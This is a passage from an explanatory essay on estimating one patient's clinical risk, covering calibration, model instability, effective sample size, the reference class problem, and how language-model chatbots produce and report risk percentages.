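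Weak calibration also requires that the estimates be neither too extreme nor too cautious. Analysts check this with two numbers, an intercept that should be 0 and a slope that should be 1. A slope below 1 means high estimates are too high and low ones too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the estimates were too extreme and too high overall. The overestimation is surprising because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the development data (31%). Re-estimating the coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration.

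The usual test is for moderate calibration, which means that estimates match observed frequencies at every level of risk. Checking this takes a lot of data. One suggested minimum is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, so if the outcome is death and 18% of patients die, a validation study needs about 1,100 patients to include 200 deaths.

A model that passes this test supports a statement about people with the same estimated risk, who may have little else in common. In the breast cancer validation described earlier, the interval for women with an estimated risk of 80% ran from 78% to 100%. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor could therefore tell a patient that, of 100 people with the same estimated risk, between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence.

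*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows how badly this can turn out, using an artificial population of 50 men and 50 women:

| Group | Patients | Model's estimate | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Women | 40 | 80% | 90% |
| Men | 40 | 20% | 10% |
| Women | 10 | 20% | 60% |

Of the 50 people with an estimate of 80%, 4 men and 36 women have the outcome, which is 80%. Of the other 50, whose estimate is 20%, 4 men and 6 women have it, which is 20%. The model therefore has perfect moderate calibration, but neither estimate matches the outcome rate among the men or among the women.

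*A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) argues that moderate calibration guarantees non-harmful decisions, meaning that using the model is at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. The guarantee applies to the population as a whole. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose estimate is above 50%, which makes sense if an unnecessary treatment does as much harm as a necessary one does good. They would treat ten men, six of whom don't need it, so treating none of the men would be better. They would leave ten women untreated, six of whom do need treatment, so treating all the women would be better.

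Strong calibration would rule this out, but it has to hold for every combination of characteristics. Even the invented model, with only four predictors, has 480 combinations for patients aged 30 to 89, so a validation with 1,100 patients would have on average about two patients per combination.

Hospital records contain patients' outcomes but not their risks, so researchers can test for strong calibration only in a simulation, where they set each patient's true risk themselves. (Whether real patients have a true individual risk is disputed.) *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses a simulation to test general-purpose models already trained on large numbers of tables. Its test for strong calibration is approximate and requires, among other things, an error of no more than 3 percentage points for 90% of patients.

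### The same method, different patients

If the developers of the invented model had collected their data a year later, they would have had different patients and slightly different coefficients, and the woman's estimate might have been 7% or 12%. Model instability is this change in one patient's estimate when someone rebuilds the model on other data or with other reasonable choices. A validation wouldn't reveal it, because it tests only the model that the developers ended up with.

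Developers can measure part of the instability in a patient's estimate without collecting new data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend bootstrapping. Software draws patients at random from the development data, allowing repeats, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It then repeats every model-building step on the new dataset and applies the resulting model to the original patients. After at least 200 rounds, the spread of each patient's estimates shows how much the original estimate depended on which patients were in the development data.

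Riley and colleagues examined the stability of individual predictions using data from GUSTO-I, a trial of treatments for heart attack. They built one model of 30-day mortality on all 40,830 patients, 2,851 of whom died, and another on a random 500, of whom 35 died. The smaller model gave one patient a 24% risk of death, with a bootstrap interval from about 8% to 58%. That interval is so wide that a doctor could cite the same model to call the patient either low-risk or high-risk.

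More data reduces this kind of instability, but stable individual estimates require far more data than stable averages. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, 1,000 models were each built on a different sample of 100 patients. Their estimates for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. At the recommended minimum sample for that model, 385 patients, the calibration curves became reasonably stable, but estimates for individuals still varied a great deal. Even with 5,000 patients, estimates for a person with a true risk of 50% could range from about 40% to 60%. Meeting the minimum helps stabilize the average and overall range of estimates, but the model may still be unreliable for many of the people who will use it.

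Instability can also change the best single estimate. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is 5% or more. The fitted formula gives him 5.1%, but the average of his bootstrap estimates is 4.7%. Riley and colleagues prefer the average, which would mean no biopsy.

### The same patient, different models

Bootstrapping varies the patients but keeps the method fixed, although other developers could reasonably choose different predictors, a different way to handle missing data or a different type of model.

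In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of such choices on QRISK, which British doctors use to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They used the records of 3,855,660 patients in England. (The abstract gives 3,792,474, but in the results that is the estimated number of people who would fall below the treatment threshold.) Their model A had the same predictors as QRISK2, the version then in use, and each later model added one more change. For people whose estimated risk was 9% to 10% under model A, the table shows the range containing the middle 95% of their estimates under each later model. Harrell's C measures discrimination on the same scale as the AUROC.

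| Model | Change | Range, women | Range, men | C, women | C, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | QRISK2 predictors | 9–10% | 9–10% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| B | Adds QRISK3 predictors, such as migraine | 8.0–13.5% | 8.4–11.8% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| C | Adds anxiety, alcohol abuse, recent use of health care and others | 7.7–16.1% | 8.3–13.8% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| D | Adds calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 5.5–13.2% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
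| E | Adds region | 4.6–15.5% | 5.1–13.7% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| F | Fills in missing values differently | 4.4–16.3% | 4.6–15.8% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Model A's 95% confidence intervals did not reflect this. For women in this group, they ranged on average from 9.1% to 9.9%. The intervals were narrow because data from millions of patients left very little sampling uncertainty, and they did not account for uncertainty about the choice of predictors and methods.

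English guidelines recommend considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when a patient's risk reaches 10%. Pate and colleagues estimated that in 2016, 6.65 million people in England would have been above that threshold under model A, and that 3.79 million of them would have been below it under model F.

Part of the range from 4.4% to 16.3% has an identifiable cause, though. Most of the downward movement comes from adding the calendar year. Rates of heart disease and stroke were falling by about 4% a year, so a model that ignored the trend overestimated risk for recent patients. The direction of this error is known, and developers can correct it. C hardly changed partly because a trend that lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion doesn't affect how patients rank within a given year.

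Some of the remaining variation in estimates is what new information should produce. A woman whose estimate rises when a model includes her anxiety and frequent prescriptions has moved into a different reference class, much as the invented patient does between the estimates of 18% and 9%. Estimates are harder to defend when they rely on guesses for missing data. Doctors had recorded a cholesterol ratio for fewer than 40% of patients, and QRISK fills such gaps with an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

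A later comparison, *The consistency of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks* (Li and three colleagues, The BMJ, 2020), came closer to isolating the effect of the choice of method. It fitted 12 families of machine learning models and 7 statistical models to the same health records, with similar risk factors in each. C was about 0.87 for all 19, but the estimates for individual patients varied widely, especially for those at higher risk. Part of the disagreement arose because most of the machine learning models did not account for censoring by default and so substantially underestimated risk.

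Barreñada and colleagues went furthest in separating the sources of instability. Their models estimated the chance that an ovarian tumour was cancerous, always from the same six predictors. They tried 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining measurements or handling missing data, and training data from 3 hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. That makes 594 combinations. They ran each on 100 random training samples and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients from Leuven. For each patient, they measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates:

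| Patients in each training sample | Average width, sampling alone | Average width, all sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

Larger training samples almost eliminated the variation caused by sampling but barely reduced the total variation. Doctors commonly use a 10% risk of cancer as a threshold in this setting. With 10,000 training patients, an average of 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of that threshold from the majority, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. The average AUROC was about 0.93, which is excellent.

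The 39-point figure probably overstates how much good models disagree. The 59,400 models included some that no careful hospital would adopt, with an AUROC as low as 0.83 or no clinical utility. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from about a thousand real patients per hospital. But every model used the same six predictors, so the figure leaves out disagreement caused by the choice of predictors, which Pate and colleagues found also matters.

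Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can improve decisions on average even if its individual estimates are unreliable, and that this average benefit is enough to justify using it. This is possible because many patients are so far above or below the threshold that any decent model would lead to the same advice. The problem is mostly with patients near the threshold, for whom two equally good models can produce opposite recommendations. Whether such a patient is advised to have surgery may depend partly on which model the hospital bought.

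### How many patients an estimate is worth

A cohort statistic comes with an obvious sign of its precision, the number of patients behind it. An individual estimate doesn't, and the size of the development dataset is a poor substitute, because some kinds of patient may hardly appear in it. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, propose an equivalent. They imagine a group of patients who all share the new patient's predictor values, and ask how large the group would have to be for a simple count to be as precise as the model's estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the answer is

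$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p})},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p})$ is the variance of the estimate across models built on different samples.

Suppose that the standard error of the invented 9% is 1.5 percentage points, so that the model's 95% interval is about 6% to 12%. The effective sample size is then $0.09 \times 0.91 / 0.015^2$, or 364, which is the number of women with normal blood pressure and no history of cancer that a search would need to find to be as precise. The search found 120, of whom 11 died, and its 95% interval is about 5% to 16%. The model is more precise because it also uses data from other patients, but that gain is real only if its formula is right.

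The effective sample size can be very small for unusual patients. Thomassen and colleagues took 1,214 patients from the heart attack trial, 28 of whom had arrived in shock. In a model based on age and shock, the effective sample size for those 28 was between 22 and 56. Telling one of them that the estimate came from a study of 1,214 people would be true but misleading. Leaving shock out of the model would greatly increase their effective sample size, but the estimate would no longer account for one of the strongest signs that a patient may die.

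The measure can also show the groups for which the data are inadequate. Riley and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients starting chemotherapy in which estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, a difference that an overall measure of performance can hide.

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, extended the method to machine learning. They trained five types of model on the trial's 23,034 American patients, using the same candidate predictors. On 17,796 patients from other countries, all five discriminated about equally well, with C statistics of 0.82 or 0.83, and calibration was similar. The effective sample sizes among the American patients were not similar at all:

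| Model | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks its coefficients) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

For the typical patient, the random forest's estimate was as uncertain as a percentage based on four people. This may be due more to the settings than to random forests in general. Thomassen and colleagues used the software's default settings to save computing time. Riley and Collins tried a random forest with default settings on 752 heart attack patients, and an individual's estimate from a bootstrap model differed from the original model's estimate by an average of 4.7 percentage points. When they limited each tree to three levels, the average difference fell to 1.9 points, the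 same as for a regression on the same data.

The highest value for logistic regression, 63,125, is almost three times the number of patients in the dataset. This happens when the estimated risk is close to zero, where the formula lets the estimate vary only slightly. The effective sample size therefore expresses a variance, not a count of people. If a screen described the invented 9% as "based on 364 patients like her", a doctor might reasonably assume that these were real patients whose records could be looked up.

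The effective sample size also measures only sampling uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the model is correct, so it does not capture the kind of disagreement that Pate and colleagues found between models with different predictors. The five models in the table often gave the same patient quite different risks, including patients for whom the logistic regression had an effective sample size in the thousands.

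A hospital usually can't calculate these figures for its own patients because, as Riley and colleagues point out, most models give users only a single estimate. Calculating the uncertainty of that estimate requires the original data, a set of bootstrap models or, for a regression, a table of how uncertain the coefficients are and how their errors are related. Thomassen and colleagues suggest that developers supply a stripped-down copy of every bootstrap model with the main one. Software could then run the invented woman's four facts through 200 versions of the formula and show the doctor how far the estimates spread around 9%.

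## What a group's frequency says about one member

Even if all 200 versions of the formula returned exactly 9%, that would still be the death rate expected among women who share four facts with the patient. Choosing other facts about her would put her in a different group with a different death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, where a reference class is the group whose frequency someone applies to a single case.

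### One woman, several correct death rates

Suppose that the 200 invented women divide up as follows, with intervals by Wilson's method:

| Group | Women | Deaths | Death rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low blood pressure nor cancer | 120 | 11 | 9% | 5% to 16% |
| Low blood pressure only | 22 | 7 | 32% | 16% to 53% |
| History of cancer only | 50 | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |
| Both | 8 | 5 | 63% | 31% to 86% |
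| All | 200 | 36 | 18% | 13% to 24% |

The patient has normal blood pressure and no history of cancer. A doctor who knew only that she had never had cancer would look at 142 women, 18 of whom died (13%). A doctor who knew only her blood pressure would look at 170 women, 24 of whom died (14%). The rate would be 18% for a doctor who knew neither fact and 9% for one who knew both. She belongs to all four groups, and each percentage is correct for its group.

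Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, traces this difficulty to the logician John Venn, who described it in 1866.

A doctor can use the narrowest group available, but the estimate will be less precise. Imagine a second patient who, like eight of the 200 women, has low blood pressure and a history of cancer. Suppose four of the eight also had a strained heart on their scans, as she does, and three of those four died. Their death rate is 75%, with an interval from about 30% to 95%. The four women resemble her more closely than the 200 do, but her doctor can learn very little from their death rate, and matching her on one or two more facts would leave no women to count.

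Sometimes there is no narrowest group to choose. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. Someone could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. Neither group contains the other, and the two failure rates will usually differ. The same problem arises when a patient with epilepsy starts a new drug. Her doctor has records of her seizures on other drugs and of other patients' seizures on this one. Dawid notes that both kinds of evidence can be combined in principle, but the method relies on advanced mathematics and is hard to apply.

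### Why outcomes can't reveal individual risks

It is tempting to think that each patient has a risk of her own behind all these group rates, and that enough data would reveal it. Suppose that she does. Call a patient's own risk $p$, let it vary from patient to patient, and call its average $m$. Pick one patient at random and let $Y$ be 1 if she dies and 0 if she survives. The variance of $Y$ has two parts, the chance that remains for each patient and the differences in risk between patients:

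$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[p(1-p)]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p)}_{\text{differences}} = \left(m - E[p^2]\right) + \left(E[p^2] - m^2\right) = m(1-m).$$

The term $E[p^2]$, which depends on how widely the risks are spread, cancels out. The total depends only on the average.

At one extreme is an equal-risk population, in which every woman has an 18% chance of dying. At the other is a fixed-fate population, in which 18% of the women are certain to die and the rest are certain to live. The variance in outcome is 0.148 in both, but it comes entirely from chance in the first and entirely from differences between women in the second.

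No other feature of the deaths would help tell the two populations apart either. If someone picks two women at random from either population, the probability that both die is 3.2%, that exactly one dies is 29.5%, and that neither dies is 67.2%. Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, make the same point with a rate of 60%. A database of 20 million deaths and survivals, with no other information about the patients, would not distinguish the two populations.

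Repeated outcomes in the same person can show whether risks differ between people. Imrey and Dawid mention migraines and epileptic seizures, which a doctor can count in one person over many periods. If ten people are each observed for five months, and every person has an attack either in all five months or in none, their risks clearly differ. If most people have some months with attacks and some without, a shared risk could explain the results. The 200 women can't be compared this way because each could die only once.

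Grouping the women by their other characteristics shows part of the spread in their individual risks. If all the women had the same risk, the death rate would be about 18% in every subgroup, apart from chance, but in the table it ranges from 9% to 63%. The differences between the four subgroups account for about 11% of the total variance. If the table reflects the wider population, the standard deviation of the women's own risks must therefore be at least 13 percentage points, or slightly less after allowing for chance in the small groups. The table is compatible with any value from there up to 38 points, which would mean that each woman's outcome was already determined.

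Each additional characteristic that predicts death raises the lower figure, but no one can prove that the list is complete. Dawid asks whether the death rate would settle as the list grew, at a value he calls the "deep" risk. He sees little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the group of matching people shrinks until only the patient is left. He points out that even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might change the chance from 50% to 0 or 100%.

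### What a guarantee would cost

Even if nobody can observe an individual's risk, software could perhaps put reliable limits around it. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) examines what limits are possible without any assumptions about how risk depends on patients' characteristics. A 95% interval must contain the true probability, given the patient's recorded characteristics, for 95% of patients on average, whatever the real pattern of risk. This requirement is mild in that the interval may do worse for some kinds of patient.

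Barber's result applies when records are so detailed that no two patients match exactly. She proves that any interval meeting the requirement must then also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. That makes it very wide unless most patients' risks are close to 0 or 100%. If every patient's risk is 18%, her formula gives a minimum average width of

$$1 - \frac{0.05}{2 \times 0.18} = 0.86,$$

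or 86 percentage points. The number of patients does not appear in the formula, so a billion records would not reduce the minimum.

This is because, when no two records match, each woman's fate could be fixed by her exact combination of values, in a pattern too irregular for any sample to reveal. Data from this fixed-fate population would look the same as data from the equal-risk population, where every woman has an 18% risk. A guaranteed interval has to be valid for both populations, so it must usually include 18% in case the risks are equal, and 0% or 100% in case the fates are fixed.

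One way to get a narrower interval is to make an assumption, as the invented model does with its logistic formula.

Using less detail also works. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that assumption-free intervals can shrink as data accumulate if the number of distinct combinations of characteristics is small compared with the square of the number of patients. The table has only four combinations, so its 200 women are plenty. With a million patients, the limit is around a trillion equally common combinations, which 40 yes-or-no facts can produce. In practice, some combinations are much more common than others, so Lee and Barber count only as many as it takes to cover most patients.

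However, using less detail changes what the interval estimates. The range of 5% to 16% for the 120 women is an estimate of the average risk among women with normal blood pressure and no history of cancer. Individual women's risks could vary widely around that average without making the interval wrong.

When records are this detailed, data alone can't guarantee that a model's estimate is close to the true conditional probability for every patient. The estimates could still all be very close, so Barber's theorem doesn't show that they are inaccurate.

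### A margin of error for one person

Forensic psychologists have argued about this problem for years, because courts use risk scores when deciding whom to detain. The card game described earlier, with its interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal, came from that dispute. Hart, Michie and Cooke used it to explain their analysis of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the data they used, 192 of 618 violent offenders committed another violent act. The rate rose steadily from none of the 11 people in the lowest category to all nine in the highest.

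In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35%) were violent again. According to Imrey and Dawid, Hart and colleagues calculated two 95% intervals for this figure, 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual. They calculated the wider interval by keeping the 35% in Wilson's formula and changing the number of people from 116 to 1. Hart and colleagues concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" at the individual level.

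Imrey and Dawid reply that applying Wilson's formula to a sample of one describes an impossible observation, a single offender of whom 35% reoffends. The formula is also an approximation that fails in such small samples. When the true risk is 20%, a nominal 95% interval based on one person contains it only 80% of the time. Their main objection is that changing the sample size can't change what the interval estimates. Wilson's formula estimates the rate in the group that supplied the data, whether the group has 116 members or 100,000. Estimating an offender's own risk would require data on that offender's repeated behaviour. Without such data, there is no interval for that risk, not even a very wide one.

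Later papers making the same argument used regression instead. In one, Cooke and Michie used a formula meant for continuous measurements such as height, which doesn't apply to yes-or-no outcomes. In another, Hart and Cooke calculated valid intervals from 90 offenders, 16 of whom had reoffended. Each interval described the group of people with a given score, and the intervals were wide because the sample was small.

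Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics, but they concede to the critics that nobody can give tight limits for a person's own risk from data like these, with a score or any other method. They deny that a court needs such limits. If a score separates more dangerous groups from less dangerous ones, acting on it can prevent violence and spare people from needless detention, even though nobody can say which offenders account for the benefit. Whether this justifies detaining a particular man is a question of justice, which they leave to social policy. A patient choosing a treatment is in an easier position, because the choice with the best average result among people like her is usually also her own best bet.

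Imrey and Dawid trace much of the confusion to phrases such as "her risk". They prefer to call the rate in a group chosen to match the person an "individualized" risk, and reserve "individual" risk for whatever might be unique to her. By these definitions, the invented model's 9% is an individualized risk.

### What the 9% could mean

Some writers conclude that a patient has no single risk to estimate. Stern starts from a comparison in which two intensive-care models of similar accuracy gave risk estimates more than 20 percentage points apart for a fifth of patients. He argues that such disagreement is inevitable, and illustrates this with six patients, three of whom have the event. A method sorts them into a high-risk half, in which two of three have the event, and a low-risk half, in which one of three does. There are nine ways to do this, all with identical calibration and discrimination,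 and each patient is in the high-risk half in some of them and the low-risk half in others.

The example shows that a method's accuracy across a group doesn't determine which risk group each patient belongs in. It doesn't show that the patients have no risks of their own, since whether each would have the event could have been fixed from the start. The nine methods can also be combined. Suppose that two of them agree about one patient with the event and one without it, and disagree about the other four. The patient both methods rate as high-risk has the event, the patient both rate as low-risk doesn't, and two of the other four do. Using the disagreement between the methods therefore produces narrower groups.

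Stern's practical advice is sounder. He recommends stating the probability of a heart attack *given* a named set of risk factors, because the probability depends on which factors the model uses.

Dawid also denies that absolute individual risks exist, but he doesn't think this makes every estimate equally good. He proposes judging forecasts by their calibration in every subgroup that someone could identify from the information available beforehand. Suppose a doctor knows only the age, sex and diagnosis of 200 women, and gives each an 18% risk of death. With nothing else to separate the women, the forecasts pass. Once the doctor also knows who has high blood pressure or a history of cancer, the forecasts must also be calibrated for the 120 women with neither. They imply about 22 deaths in that group, but only 11 occurred, so the forecasts fail.

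According to Dawid, if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test over an endless series of cases, their probabilities must become almost identical. The choice of information therefore nearly determines the forecasts, and 18% and 9% can each be right for a doctor who knows the corresponding facts. But the result holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the figure for one woman, or for any finite number of women, and still pass. No method can guarantee that a forecaster will pass.

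For a single case, Dawid recommends considering everything known about the person and then asking what odds one would accept on a bet. Group rates would "inform, but not directly constrain" the answer. A doctor who knows that the invented patient walked two miles a day until last week might give a figure below 9%. How far below is a matter of judgment, and only a record of many such adjustments could show whether they improve the forecasts. Dawid warns that practitioners are often far more confident in their judgment than its accuracy justifies. He also sees a case for using only a few characteristics, because forecasts based on very detailed information are harder to check.

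Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, asks what kind of thing such a probability is. When doctors say that a statin lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack, they seem to mean that the drug changes something in the patient. Philosophers call this kind of physical tendency a propensity. A fair die with 100 faces, three of them grey, has a 3% propensity to land on grey, which anyone can work out by examining the die.

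Fuller thinks this is the wrong model for medical evidence. A study in which 3% of people have a heart attack is more like an urn in which 3% of the balls are grey. The probability that a ball drawn at random is grey comes from counting the balls in the urn, and the drawn ball need not have any tendency to be grey. He adds that chance may not govern illnesses at all. Even if it does, the average tendency in a population could be a poor guide to most of its members. He allows that patients may have propensities but denies that studies measure them directly.

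One proposal is to treat a patient's probability as a rational degree of belief. A probability of 3% then expresses how strongly a doctor should expect a heart attack if the study is the only relevant evidence. To decide about a statin, the doctor compares two such probabilities, perhaps 3% without the drug and 2% with it. The doctor doesn't have to assume that the drug would prevent a heart attack in exactly one identifiable person in every hundred. It might prevent three and cause two, with the same net effect.

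Fuller's account explains how a percentage can apply to one woman when nobody has measured anything inside her that corresponds to it, but it doesn't settle which percentage to use. He acknowledges that the degree of belief still comes from a fact about a population, and that the evidence is more relevant the more that population has in common with the patient. The doctor still has to choose between 18%, 14%, 13% and 9%. Dawid's answer to that problem is to use the information one has and test the resulting forecasts.

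### Narrower groups and rare patients

For treatment decisions, the choice of group can matter more than the philosophical question of what a group's frequency means for one member. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* that evidence-based medicine has traditionally used everyone in a trial as the reference class, even though many doctors believe patients respond differently to the same treatment.

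Researchers had reason to be cautious about the usual approach of comparing subgroups one characteristic at a time, such as men with women and then people with diabetes with people without it. Even if a treatment works equally well for everyone, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparent difference. These comparisons can also miss real differences. And as *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* points out, each person belongs to several subgroups at once, which may differ in whether and how they benefit. A woman with diabetes could belong to one subgroup that seems to benefit and another that doesn't.

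Kent and colleagues recommend using several characteristics together to estimate a patient's outcome under each treatment. One version begins with a model that predicts each patient's risk before treatment. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* applies this approach to a stroke trial, dividing patients into four groups by predicted risk. Instead of a choice between the 13% for women without cancer and the 14% for women with normal blood pressure, a model of this kind gives the invented patient one estimate that accounts for both facts.

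The case for narrower groups is strongest when an average combines two very different kinds of patient. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) gives an example from lung cancer. About 10% to 15% of Western patients with the most common form have a mutation in a gene called EGFR. Nearly 70% of them respond to drugs that target it, compared with 10% of unselected patients. At that rate, patients with the mutation would alone produce a response rate of 7% to 10.5% in the whole population. They therefore account for most or all of the responses, and the 10% average is far too low for them and too high for the other patients.

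The fallacy named in the title of Azhir and colleagues' paper concerns how developers train prediction models. Training usually minimizes the average error over all patients, so common kinds of patient have the most influence on the model. The paper describes a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after she took a common antibiotic for acne. The hospital's early-warning system, trained mostly on lung failure from infections and injuries, never raised an alert.

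With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimizing the average squared error gives the correct conditional average for every kind of patient, however rare, so they go too far in calling this neglect an inherent consequence of the method. Predictions for rare patients are poor when the model is too simple to treat them separately or was trained on too few of them. A search would have had the same difficulty with the 23-year-old, since a hospital might have no earlier case to count.

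One of their remedies is to give clinically important cases more weight during training. That can help a simple model, but it can also distort probabilities. If developers counted every death five times, a true risk of 9% would come out as 33%. That figure might be useful for triggering an alarm, but it would overstate the patient's risk of dying within three months. Their proposal to check calibration separately in rare cases could catch such an error if there are enough rare cases to check.

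*An N-of-1 Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem for Precision Medicine* (Fard, Azhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of specialized AI agents that estimate how unusual a patient is and refer her to a clinician when she is too unusual or when the agents disagree too much. In medicine, "N-of-1" normally refers to a trial in a single patient, who tries different treatments in turn. But the proposed agents would still draw their risk estimates from models trained on other people. It is more useful that they can withhold an estimate when few past patients resemble the present one.

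### If every prediction comes from a group

One objection to distinguishing cohort statistics from individual estimates is that both describe groups. If the 9% is a death rate among similar women, the doctor has one broad cohort statistic and one narrow one. Calling the narrow one an individual estimate only makes it seem more precise than it is.

The mathematics gives this objection a good deal of support, because there is no sharp line between counting and modelling. A logistic regression fitted to the 200 women, using only low blood pressure, a history of cancer and a term for having both, will give 9%, 32%, 26% and 63%, exactly the death rates in the table. Without the term for having both, its estimates will differ somewhat from the table.

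A count and a forecast are different claims, even when they contain the same number. Suppose the search finds 11 deaths among 120 women, and the model also gives the patient a 9% risk. If her hospital then adopts a treatment that halves mortality, the count will still be correct, but the 9% forecast will be about twice her actual risk.

*The Risk GP Model* (Fuller and Flores, 2015) describes two steps that lead from a group's frequency to a prediction about one member. A doctor first generalizes from the people studied to a wider population of patients, and then applies that population's rate to one patient. The first step fails when a new treatment means that current patients no longer fare like past ones. The second fails when the doctor knows something that sets this patient apart. Describing the cohort requires neither step, but anyone who uses a cohort statistic to answer a question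 phrased as a prediction takes both, usually without saying so.

New facts about the patient also distinguish the two claims, because they should change her estimate but not the group's count. Suppose her blood pressure drops during her first night in hospital. The count is still 11 deaths among 120 women, but the invented formula now gives 29% if the model allows for measurements taken after admission. If the screen still shows 9% the next morning, that figure is for women with normal blood pressure, which she no longer has.

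## What a language model does when asked to predict

A doctor can ask a chatbot the question about the 75-year-old woman and get a percentage. The language model behind the chatbot can produce it in three ways. It can quote a cohort statistic from a published study or a database search. It can pass her details to a prediction model and report the result. Or it can generate a number from its own weights, the numerical values it acquired in training, without consulting any patient records or tested model.

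### Three routes to the same sentence

Suppose that each route gives 18%. (The prediction model here uses only her age, sex and diagnosis, unlike the one that returned 9%.) An accurate report of the result would depend on the route:

| Source of the number | Accurate report |
|---|---|
| Database search | "Of 200 women of about her age with this diagnosis, 36 (18%) died within 90 days of admission." |
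| Prediction model | "A model that uses age, sex and diagnosis estimates that she has an 18% risk of dying within 90 days." |
| The language model's weights | "The chatbot's own guess is that she has an 18% risk of dying within 90 days. It has not searched any records or run a tested model." |

A chatbot could shorten all three to "Her risk is about 18%."

Shortening the search result turns a finding about 200 women in the past into a claim about this patient's future, and it drops the denominator and the 90-day limit. The prediction model's result changes less because it was already a forecast for one patient, although the doctor no longer knows which facts the model used. The chatbot's own guess loses only its warning, but the doctor may then assume that there is a cohort to inspect or a validation to read.

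The short sentence also hides mistakes made in producing it. A search may have selected the wrong patients, as GPT-5-mini's queries often did. A published figure may be too broad. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) points out that even a well-estimated table of risks by diagnosis leaves out the variation in risk among patients who share a diagnosis.

A prediction model may need inputs that the chart doesn't contain. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a language model extracts facts from case reports and ordinary code calculates a clinical score from them. One such score is the Wells score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism. When Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, the text contained enough to determine the result in only 19% of 125 cases. Filling the gaps by treating every missing fact as normal gave the right Wells category in 81% of cases, but only 22% for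 the HEART score, which doctors use for chest pain. If the invented woman had a history of cancer that her notes didn't mention, the formula described earlier would return 9% instead of 25%.

The prediction model may also be poorly calibrated. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for suspected appendicitis in children in which a language model handles the conversation and a separately trained model calculates the risk. In a test on patients from Düsseldorf, the calibration slope was 0.51, so the risk estimates were too extreme.

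### Estimates from the model's own weights

A chatbot can write "18%" in the same way as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. Researchers who can see the model's internal probabilities often use another method. They ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will die within 90 days, and compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

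If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.09 and "no" a probability of 0.41, dividing 0.09 by their sum, 0.50, gives 18%. This is the probability that the next word is "yes", given that it is either "yes" or "no". The calculation does not ensure that 18 in 100 such patients die, so the number needs the same validation as any other individual estimate.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, in fields including medicine, finance and social surveys. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts the estimates into bands and averages the gap between estimate and outcome:

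$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $\bar{p}_b$ is the band's average estimate and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of its cases that had the outcome. The median error was 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for a small Llama model. On many tasks the estimates were nearly all too high or nearly all too low. This does not harm the ranking of cases, and the median AUROC was above 0.7 for both models.

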